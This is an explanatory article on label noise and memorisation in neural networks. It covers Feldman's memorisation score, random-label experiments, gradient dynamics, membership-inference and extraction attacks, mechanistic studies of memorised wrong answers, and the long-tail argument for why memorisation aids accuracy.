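# Label noise, data quality and the unintended memorisation of training data

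## What are label noise and memorisation?

Most machine-learning models learn from examples. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers collect thousands of photographs, attach an answer to each one, called its label, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. Label noise means that some of the labels are wrong, and the noise rate is the share of examples with a wrong label. Memorisation means that a model stores details of particular training examples, as distinct from patterns that many examples share. The two topics are connected because a stray wrong label follows no pattern, so a model that reproduces it has nearly always memorised it.

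CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes that include cats, dogs and trucks. Suppose that one of the 50,000 shows a cat and carries the label "dog". Given this photo, the model outputs a probability for each of the ten classes. A quantity called the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

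$$\ell = -\log p(\text{label})$$

If the model gives "dog" a probability of 1%, the loss on the mislabelled cat is about 4.6. If it gives "dog" 95%, the loss is about 0.05. Training goes through the photos in small random batches, and after each batch it adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the photos is an epoch, and training usually takes many. The procedure treats wrong labels the same as right ones, so in every epoch the mislabelled cat shifts the weights towards predicting "dog" for that photo.

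Engineers judge a trained model on test photos, which they kept out of training. Test accuracy is the share of these that the model classifies correctly, and training accuracy is the same share for the training photos. Training accuracy is usually higher. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10 with the standard precautions. It reached 92% test accuracy, but its training accuracy was still 8 points higher. This gap is small compared with those in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which describes training accuracies of 95–100% alongside test accuracies that are often between 50% and 80%.

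### Three kinds of wrong label

Labels can be wrong because a case is ambiguous, an annotator made a mistake, or an instrument measured badly (Harutyunyan, 2023, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*). Researchers classify these errors by what the probability of a wrong label depends on.

In uniform (or symmetric) noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 18%, a cat photo has a 2% chance of being labelled "dog" and the same chance of being labelled "truck". Class-dependent noise is a little more realistic, because it allows cats to be mislabelled often as dogs and almost never as trucks. A table with one probability for each pair of true class and recorded class describes it completely, and every cat photo has the same risk of being mislabelled. Under example-dependent noise (the literature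 uses "instance-dependent"), the risk varies from photo to photo. A blurred photo of a cat curled up with its back to the camera is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp portrait.

Human labelling errors are of this last kind. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR-10 training photos, with three workers per photo. They then grouped the photos of each true class into five clusters of similar-looking images and compared the errors. The pattern of errors differed between clusters of the same class far more than would be expected by chance if errors depended only on the class (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

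The distinction matters in practice because artificial noise is easier to learn from. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among the three workers cut that to 9%. Wei and colleagues also built a deliberately bad set by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. Standard training reached 92.9% test accuracy with clean labels, 87.8% with the majority-vote labels, 85–86% with the single-worker labels and 77.7% with the bad set. When the researchers replaced the human errors in the bad set with artificial class-dependent ones at matching rates, accuracy was 9 points higher. A method that works well on artificial noise may therefore do worse on real labels, and much of the older research used artificial noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most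 algorithms relied on the assumption that errors don't depend on the individual example, because errors that do are hard to model.

Some labels counted as wrong are debatable. In CIFAR-100, a related image dataset with 100 classes, the official label for a photo of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", but many workers labelled it "man".

### Labels and data quality in language models

The text that trains a language model supplies its own labels. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the words "the cat sat on the" are the input and "mat" is the label, and every other position in the sentence yields another example. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for photos. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) made the analogy explicit by counting a context as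 memorised when the model's top-ranked next token was the one in the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on pairs of requests and replies, only the tokens of the reply serve as labels, and the request is used only as input.

Wrong labels are harder to define for language models. If a web page gives the wrong date for a battle, that date is the label at that position, and a model that predicts it has fitted its training data perfectly. The broader term for language models is therefore data quality, which covers false text but also passages that may be repeated hundreds of times, abusive or dangerous text, and names, phone numbers or medical details of people who never expected a model to train on them. These faults overlap with memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points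 out that models reproduce repeated passages more readily, that repeated text is often of low quality, and that what a model reproduces may be a user's private data.

### How to measure label memorisation

Suppose the finished model answers "dog" for the mislabelled cat. That alone does not prove memorisation, since the animal might look so much like a dog that any model would say so. The test is whether the answer depends on the photo having been in the training set. Feldman turned this into a definition. For a training algorithm *A*, a dataset *S* and its *i*-th example, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*,

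$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *h* is a trained model, and *S∖i* is the dataset with that one example removed. The formula uses probabilities because the starting weights and the order of the photos vary randomly between training runs. To estimate the score, one can train many models on all 50,000 photos and many more without the cat photo, then compare how often each group classifies the cat as a dog. If 95% of the first group and 5% of the second do so, the score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed level such as 0.5.

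An ordinary, correctly labelled cat scores close to zero, because the other cat photos already teach the model what to answer. But a high score does not always mean an error. Imagine a hairless cat photographed from above, correctly labelled, which 90% of models get right after training on it and only 30% otherwise. It scores 0.60. It is an atypical example, and the score alone cannot tell it from a mistake. (Feldman proved that, under certain assumptions, a model must memorise both to reach the best accuracy.)

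Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that applying the formula directly to 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training data of some models but not others, so they could estimate every score from the same set of models. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more. These examples were a mixture of atypical photos, outliers and labelling errors.

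The definition also explains the gap between training and test accuracy. A photo left out of the training set is effectively a test photo, so the average memorisation score over the training set equals, in expectation, training accuracy minus test accuracy. The classifier with the 8-point gap had 25,000 training photos, so its scores should average about 0.08 and add up to about 2,000. About 2,200 photos with a score of 0.90 would produce that total if the rest scored zero.

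### Memorisation is not overfitting

A model overfits when it is trained for too long and keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Older work often treated memorisation as the same thing and measured both by the accuracy gap. In *SoK*, a review of the definitions, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) argue that the two are different, partly because the gap is an average and cannot show which examples a model has stored. The mislabelled cat photo, with a score of 0.90, adds only 0.000018 to the average over 50,000 examples, which is too little to notice in an accuracy figure.

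Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed the same thing with text in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They stopped training when the loss on held-out text was lowest, before overfitting began. Given the sentence's opening words and the first few digits, the model completed the number. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store all 5 megabytes of its training text. This is called unintended memorisation because the model stored a detail that its task does not need, as knowing one person's number does not help predict financial news.

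Tirumala and colleagues found that larger language models memorise more of their training text before they start to overfit. However, their measure is weaker evidence of memorisation than the planted number, because it also counts tokens that any good model would predict.

Memorisation can also occur without useful learning. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave the CIFAR-10 training photos random labels and trained twenty networks on them. The networks fitted almost every label, which is close to interpolation, where a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones. On new photos their accuracy stayed near chance, about 10%, and they disagreed with one another. By Feldman's equality, their average memorisation score is close to 0.90. Heavy memorisation can therefore occur with test accuracy of either 92% or 10%, so test accuracy alone is a poor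 guide to what a model has stored.

### Verbatim memorisation

A model that generates text can store whole passages as well as single labels. Verbatim memorisation means that the model has stored a training passage closely enough to reproduce it word for word, or nearly so. The usual test, used for example in *FictionalQA* (2025), splits a training passage in two, prompts the model with the first part, and checks whether its continuation matches the second part exactly.

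This test leaves out half of Feldman's subtraction. A model may complete a passage correctly because the ending was easy to guess. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, so success is no evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) add the missing half by running the same test on similar passages that were not in the training data. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training set, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced 7.5% of ten-token endings from its training data and 1.8% of those from outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. Short matches are therefore weak evidence, and a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with text that the model cannot have stored.

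### Attacks, canaries and false alarms

Membership inference is an attack meant to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the record and classifies it as a member if the loss is low, because training lowers the loss on the records used for training.

Extraction means getting a model to output passages of its training data, for instance by prompting it with the start of a passage and collecting the continuation. This gives the attacker the content itself, whereas membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has.

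A canary is an invented record, such as an email with a made-up four-digit code, that an auditor plants in the training data. Because the auditor knows the code and how often it appeared, they can check after training whether the model reproduces it or ranks it above codes that nobody planted. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*.

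Membership can itself be sensitive. If the training data came from a clinic's patients, being in it reveals that a person was a patient. An attack can do this kind of harm only if it is reliable when it identifies someone as a member, which average accuracy does not measure. In their 2021 work on membership inference, Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but A exposes some people completely, while B is practically useless. The simple loss-based attack resembled B. Against the classifier with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

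Rezaei and Liu (2020) stress in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference is even harder in real populations, because most records were never in the training data. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, an attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members flags 600 people correctly and 39,600 wrongly. An attack that flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members flags 100 correctly and 99 wrongly. The second attack finds fewer members, but about half of the people it flags are members, compared with about 1.5% for the first.

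Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging no more than, say, 1 non-member in 1,000. The loss-based attack scored zero on this measure. Recent work still uses it, including *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes a new attack. But because the measure averages over members, it can miss a severe leak of one of them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes a defence that leaks one training record in full and still passes the test.

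## Why do models memorise wrong labels?

Training lowers the loss on every example, including the mislabelled ones. Early on, a network lowers it fastest by learning patterns that many examples share. Later, most of the remaining loss comes from examples that break those patterns, and a large network has enough weights to fit them one by one.

### Networks can fit random labels

Attri and Guth, whose networks fitted almost every random label, were repeating a well-known experiment from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Researchers used to credit the good test accuracy of large networks either to their design or to regularisation, measures that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training several standard image classifiers on the true labels and then,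 from scratch, on a copy of the data with random labels, keeping all other settings the same.

Random labels have no connection to the photos, so the researchers expected training to fail or slow down sharply. But a small version of Inception, a standard image network, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, while its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than chance. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes, and a larger Inception network gave the random label for 95.20% of these photos, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the noise rate. The same network can therefore learn the patterns that remain in the data and memorise the wrong labels.

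Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can give any labels to *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights. Their CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment matters here because random labels would have left the training error high if training could reach only simple models.

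### Regularisation mostly slows memorisation

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, cut the share of random ImageNet labels that the network fitted from 95.20% to 87.81%. With both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, the share was 91.18%. The exception was AlexNet, an older image network, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay on. Regularisation did help with true labels. When Zhang and colleagues removed weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the photos, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is still far above chance, so regularisation can't be the main reason that networks work on new photos.

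Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, got better results from regularisation by testing each method at many strengths. At suitable settings, dropout lowered training accuracy on random labels without making networks trained on real labels less accurate on new photos.

Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* that standard regularisation slows the memorisation of wrong labels but does not prevent it. They made 80% of the labels wrong in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network that learned to read the digits and stored none of the errors would match about 20% of these labels. Networks trained with dropout or weight decay quickly matched more than 20%, and did poorly on clean digits. The researchers also proved that a network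 with no stored information about the errors must fail to match at least 80% of the training labels, but just one stored bit per example lowers that minimum to 40.5%.

More targeted restrictions can work better. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes adding an output that predicts random labels from a network's internal state, and penalising the network when those predictions are correct. On ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, the penalty reduced accuracy on the mislabelled training photos, while accuracy on the others stayed high. For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning only a small set of weights resists noise rates of 20–60% better than fine-tuning all of them.

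### Networks usually learn patterns first

Networks learn some real examples more easily than others, whereas all examples would be about equally hard if networks simply stored their training data. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. The examples differed much less when the data was random. Some real examples fit simple patterns that a network can learn within one epoch, and random data has few such patterns.

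They then replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out data peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The network's decision boundaries, where its prediction switches from one class to another, also became more complicated in this later phase. More of the held-out photos lay so close to a boundary that altering the pixels slightly would change the prediction.

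Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, followed the mislabelled photos themselves. They changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained ResNet-34, another standard image network. Early in training, it gave the true class for many of the mislabelled photos. Later it gave the wrong labels. The mislabelled cat from the previous section would thus come out as a cat for a number of epochs before it came out as a dog. (Several training methods exploit this early phase to find or correct wrong labels.)

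The label errors that a network memorises are specific to individual training examples. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained networks on noisy MNIST labels and measured how closely the predictions followed the noise. This measure rose on the training digits as the networks memorised the labels, but stayed near zero on held-out digits with freshly drawn errors. One of their tests also shows that noise can contain a pattern. When every training label was wrong, a picture of a seven could have any label except "seven", so the networks learned to avoid the true class and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

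### How the gradient produces two phases

The gradient describes how the loss changes when the network's weights change. Take a network with two classes, "cat" and "dog", and let *z* be its score for "cat". The probability of "cat" is *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Write *y* = 1 if the label is "cat" and *y* = 0 if it is "dog". For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label:

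$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=p-y$$

Suppose the training set has 100 cat photos, 95 labelled "cat" and 5 labelled "dog", and the network gives them all the same probability *p* of "cat". Each correctly labelled photo pulls the "cat" score up with strength 1 − *p*, and each mislabelled one pulls it down with strength *p*.

| Probability of "cat" | Pull of the 95 clean photos | Pull of the 5 mislabelled photos | Net pull |
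|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 45 towards "cat" |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 4 towards "dog" |

Early in training, the clean photos have much more influence on the network because there are more of them. As the network fits them, their influence fades because little error remains to correct. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, each mislabelled photo has 99 times as much influence as a clean one.

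A model that had to give all 100 photos the same probability of "cat" would settle at 0.95 and memorise nothing. The five wrong labels would then account for three quarters of the remaining loss. A network can reduce the loss further by using details that distinguish the five mislabelled photos to lower the probability of "cat" for them alone, which removes their loss without raising the loss on the other 95.

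Harutyunyan and colleagues give a general version of this argument, which they take from earlier work by Achille and Soatto. The expected training loss splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected loss}=H(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})-I(w;\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})+\text{mismatch}$$

The first part is how uncertain the labels **y** remain given the photos **x**. The last is how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. The middle part, which is subtracted, is the information about the labels that the weights *w* store beyond what the photos imply. A network with perfectly accurate probabilities, such as the model that settles at 0.95, can therefore still lower its training loss by memorising errors.

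### What the example leaves out

In a real network, the pulls act on weights that all the photos share. Liu and colleagues write the full gradient for *n* examples as

$$\nabla L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i\,(p_i-y_i)$$

where *Jᵢ* describes how strongly the scores for photo *i* respond to each weight. Photos that look alike affect the scores through much the same weights, so ordinary cats reinforce one another. Wrong labels scattered over many classes pull in different directions and partly cancel out early in training, as the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains. This makes the early advantage of clean labels larger than a simple count suggests. Errors that follow a pattern, such as cats that annotators often label as dogs, would cancel less. The example also gives all photos the same probability, whereas a real network fits clear photos sooner than odd ones.

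Measurements on a real network nevertheless show the same conflict. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) reports separate gradients for clean and mislabelled photos in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Between epochs 15 and 20, the mislabelled tenth contributed about as much to the gradient as all the clean photos together. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

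Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary, first learns the correct pattern and then memorises wrong labels. Their data are two clouds of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are points, and a fixed share of the points get random labels. At first, gradient descent moves the boundary towards the correct position, and the classifier predicts the true labels of more of the mislabelled points. The clean points then contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled points contribute more, until the classifier fits every wrong label. It can do this because the large number of dimensions gives it enough directions in which to fit individual points.

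The order can also be reversed. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition, where the task is to add two numbers below 113 and take the remainder after dividing by 113. At the start of training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than clean ones. In this task, 40 + 50 and 40 + 51 have different answers, so learning one answer may help little with the other until the network finds the rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers saw the same order in a three-layer network on MNIST. They computed each update from the whole dataset rather than from small batches, and they suggest that a wrong label can then produce a stronger signal per example. The claim that networks learn patterns first is therefore well supported for ordinary training on images, but it doesn't always hold.

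### Wrong sums in a small language model

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated whether small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, still compute the right answer after memorising a wrong one. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of these (2,000 items), they replaced the sum with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit, so that no partly correct addition could produce it. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results.

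A typical wrong item was 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The true sum is 5485, which the model never saw with that question. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled questions. After about step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers from its training data. By the end, it reproduced almost all the training answers, both right and wrong, and solved almost all new additions. The analysis concerns the first digit of the answer, which largely decides the rest. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit for a memorised item, the model nearly always completed the true sum.

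The model still worked out the correct sum for mislabelled questions, but its last layer replaced that sum with the memorised answer. The researchers found this using the logit lens, a technique that converts the internal state after a given layer directly into an answer, without using the later layers. At the second-to-last layer, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled questions and the memorised one for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%. If the model had learned to skip the addition for these questions, its internal states would have contained no trace of the true sum.

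A second task gave similar results. An eight-layer transformer learned facts about invented people, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It also learned answers to questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and some of these answers were wrong. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal state. The probe was right for more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing.

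Probes show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Du and colleagues therefore also removed parts of the computation, a method called ablation. To answer the question about Adam correctly, the model must first identify Drew. To repeat a memorised wrong answer, it could in principle ignore Drew and rely on the wording of the question. The researchers erased traces of the intermediate person, such as Drew, from the model's internal state until a probe could identify that person less than 10% of the time. The probability of the memorised answer dropped substantially, though less than the probability of correct answers to new questions. The memorised answers therefore clearly depended on identifying the intermediate person.

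Another ablation tested whether the model looks up wrong sums in something like a table. The researchers disabled attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling the heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged correct addition and did less harm to the memorised sums. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits harmed the memorised sums about as much, but barely affected correct addition. A look-up table would probably fail completely if part of the question were missing, so the milder losses suggest that each memorised answer draws on several digits at once.

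Finally, the researchers compared individual neurons before and after memorisation. One neuron responded strongly to additions with results between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. It mostly kept this behaviour after memorisation, but its activation for 3536 + 4028, which the training data gave as 6108, fell from 2.07 to 0.18. This drop helped suppress the correct answer, 7564. The researchers call these small exceptions to otherwise regular behaviour "outlier heuristics". When they put activations from the earlier model into the later one, the later model lost many of its memorised answers but could still add.

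The experiment shows in detail how a model can store wrong answers and still calculate correctly, but it used only tiny models and a low rate of random errors. Du and colleagues note that larger models could behave differently, that they did not test pretrained models, and that generalisation collapses when the noise rate is high enough.

Experiments on small synthetic tasks can also give conflicting results. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers on single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7. A model with about 1,460 weights answered these four correctly every time. Larger models, with up to 10.6 million weights, learned all the training items but always failed on the missing four. The models that could memorise did not generalise, whereas the models in *Reason to Rote* did both. The size of the training set may explain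 the difference, since Barron and White used only 196 sums, all of them correct. Even their successful small model got every addition wrong when they extended the range of numbers to 19.

### Where networks store memorised labels

Maini and colleagues tested where image classifiers store wrong labels. They trained networks on photos of which 10% were mislabelled, then reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained that layer on clean photos only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the wrong labels for the mislabelled photos, even though these weren't used in the retraining. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels, which is evidence against an older view that the early layers learn general patterns and the last layers store the exceptions.

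They then switched off neurons one at a time, most important first, until the network changed its answer for a given photo. In these image networks, a "neuron" usually meant a whole channel, a group of units that detect the same feature. An average of 5.1 neurons had to be switched off to change the answer for mislabelled photos, compared with 15.7 for clean ones. The critical neurons were scattered over many layers, in much the same way for both kinds of photo.

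This is consistent with the finding that memorised sums draw on several digits. Maini and colleagues counted how many neurons must be removed to break a memorised answer, while Du and colleagues examined which parts of the input and computation contribute to it. An answer can depend on many parts and still be fragile, because the general patterns the network has learned favour a different answer. Switching off a few neurons may be enough to make the network give that answer instead. For a correctly labelled photo, the general patterns support the label, so more neurons must be removed to change the answer.

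Memorised labels can be hard to remove cleanly from an ordinary network, even when only a few neurons are critical. Liu and Lu tried to divide their arithmetic networks into neurons for the rule and neurons for the errors, but the gain in accuracy was limited. Dividing each neuron's weights worked much better. The rule for modular addition appears in the weights as regular waves, so they kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. Networks trained with 80% wrong labels then reached nearly perfect test accuracy. They had learned the rule, but the same neurons also stored the errors that hid it. This method depends on knowing what the rule looks like, which nobody does for most real tasks.

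Training can be set up to keep memorisation separate from general learning. Maini and colleagues gave each training photo a few neurons that were active only for that photo, while other neurons were always active. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted 99.3% of the wrong labels. After the researchers switched off the photo-specific neurons, the network reproduced only 3.1% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on clean training photos fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the clean photos it then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled, which raises the question of whether some memorisation is useful.

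The recent evidence for larger language models concerns copied text and leaked answers, not wrong labels. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia, a family of public models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, could continue word for word. Memorisation was spread across the network but strongest in the lower layers. In the 1-billion-weight model, setting at most 1 in 50,000 weights to zero stopped it from reproducing the sampled passages, with little effect on its predictions for other text. However, the researchers chose those weights using the same passages, and they say the effects on the model's other predictions remain unclear.

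The timing also differed. Models usually learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, but the Pythia models learned much of the text they memorised while they were still acquiring basic grammar. One possible reason is that ordinary English text, unlike a wrong sum, is consistent with the rules the model is learning.

Other work on language models points to different locations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had memorised leaked test answers, and found that the neurons involved were most active in layers 19, 21 and 24. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) added random noise to models from several families and concluded that memorised passages depend on specific components. The location probably varies with the model and with what it has memorised. Eichin and colleagues say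 their findings may not extend to noisy labels.

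## Can a model learn well without memorising?

A model can learn well without memorising if its training data contain many examples of every kind of case it will have to handle, but real datasets rarely do. Most cat photos, for example, show ordinary cats, but a few show hairless cats or cats in costumes, and some kinds of photo appear only once. Feldman argued that a model trained on data like this must memorise some labels to reach the best possible accuracy, and some of those labels may be wrong.

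### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subgroups of similar examples. One photo of a hairless cat helps a model recognise other hairless cats, but helps much less with cats in costumes. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, but the rare ones (the "long tail") together make up a substantial part of the data. Many subgroups will therefore appear exactly once in a training set.

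Suppose the training set has a single photo of a hairless cat. If about 1 in *n* photos shows a hairless cat, memorising the label improves accuracy on new photos by roughly 1/*n*. That gain is tiny, but the gains from thousands of such photos can add up to several percentage points. Other lone photos have wrong labels or come from subgroups so rare that they will almost certainly never appear again, and memorising their labels gains nothing. With only one example of each, the training algorithm cannot distinguish useful rare cases from outliers or errors, so it has to memorise useless labels along with the useful ones or lose accuracy.

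Feldman illustrates this with an artificial dataset. For a training set of *n* = 50,000 examples, the dataset has 25,000 subgroups with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 each, and 1.25 billion with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion each. The training set would contain about 9,200 lone examples from the more common subgroups and 25,000 from the rarer ones. Someone who knew the frequencies could ignore those 25,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. An algorithm that has only the training set must treat all 34,200 alike.

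### What it costs to leave examples unfitted

Feldman's theorem puts a number on the loss. An example is unfitted if the trained model gives it a different label from the recorded one. For any training algorithm *A*,

$$\text{error}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of once-seen examples left unfitted}\right]$$

Here opt is the lowest average error that any algorithm could reach from the same amount of data. It is above zero because some subgroups never appear in training. The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once among the *n* examples:

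$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

In this formula, α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The chance that the subgroup appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the fraction is the average of α over subgroups, weighted by that chance. If the model has the wrong label for a subgroup, it makes a mistake every time that subgroup comes up, so the expected loss is the subgroup's expected frequency.

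Feldman works out the case of a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subgroup. An algorithm that got all of these wrong would lose 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, guessing gets a tenth of them right, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. The best possible error is about 15%, so not memorising these examples raises it to about 22%.

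The loss depends on subgroups with frequencies near 1/*n*. If a dataset had only very common subgroups and extremely rare ones, τ₁ would be close to zero, and an algorithm could ignore every lone example with almost no loss.

The theorem also assumes that a subgroup's frequency is independent of its label. For the theorem to apply to real photos, which never recur exactly, fitting one example must also improve predictions for the rest of its subgroup. Feldman proved that this holds for some linear classifiers and expects it to hold for deep networks. Fitting an example requires memorisation only if the model could not have predicted the label from the other data. But the theorem may understate the benefit of memorisation, since it counts only gains within a subgroup. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also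 help a model with new combinations of features.

### When the lone label may be wrong

Feldman extended the theorem to cases where labels are noisy but the recorded label is still the most likely to be correct. Failing to fit a lone example then raises the model's expected error by τ₁ times a margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label.

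Suppose there are ten equally likely classes, the labels have uniform noise at a rate of 18%, and the other data provide no information about the example. The recorded label has an 82% chance of being correct and each alternative has a 2% chance, so the margin is 0.80. At a noise rate of 60%, the recorded label has a 40% chance and each alternative has less than 7%. Fitting the recorded label is still the best choice, although that label will be wrong more often than right.

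An ordinary cat labelled "dog" is a different case. The training set has many similar photos labelled "cat", from which a model can infer the correct label. It doesn't need to memorise "dog", and doing so can do harm if it then labels similar cats as dogs. The long-tail argument therefore justifies memorising errors only among rare examples. Feldman suggests that standard benchmarks have few errors, mostly among unusual examples, and that developers have therefore tuned their training methods to memorise aggressively. Those methods may work poorly on noisier data.

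### Tests on real photos

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with the memorisation scores they had estimated from thousands of models, including 2,000 for ImageNet. They removed the 32% of ImageNet training photos with scores of at least 0.3 and trained again. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of photos at random. The memorised photos therefore improved accuracy more than average, even though some had wrong labels. But the difference is modest, and removing a photo takes away everything a model could learn from it, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of memorising its label.

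In a second test, the researchers looked for individual training photos that helped with individual test photos. They defined influence as the change in accuracy on a test photo when a given training photo is included in training. They kept pairs from the same class in which the influence was at least 0.15 and the training photo's memorisation score was at least 0.25. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test photos, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test photos, 1,298 were paired with only one training photo, as the theory predicts.

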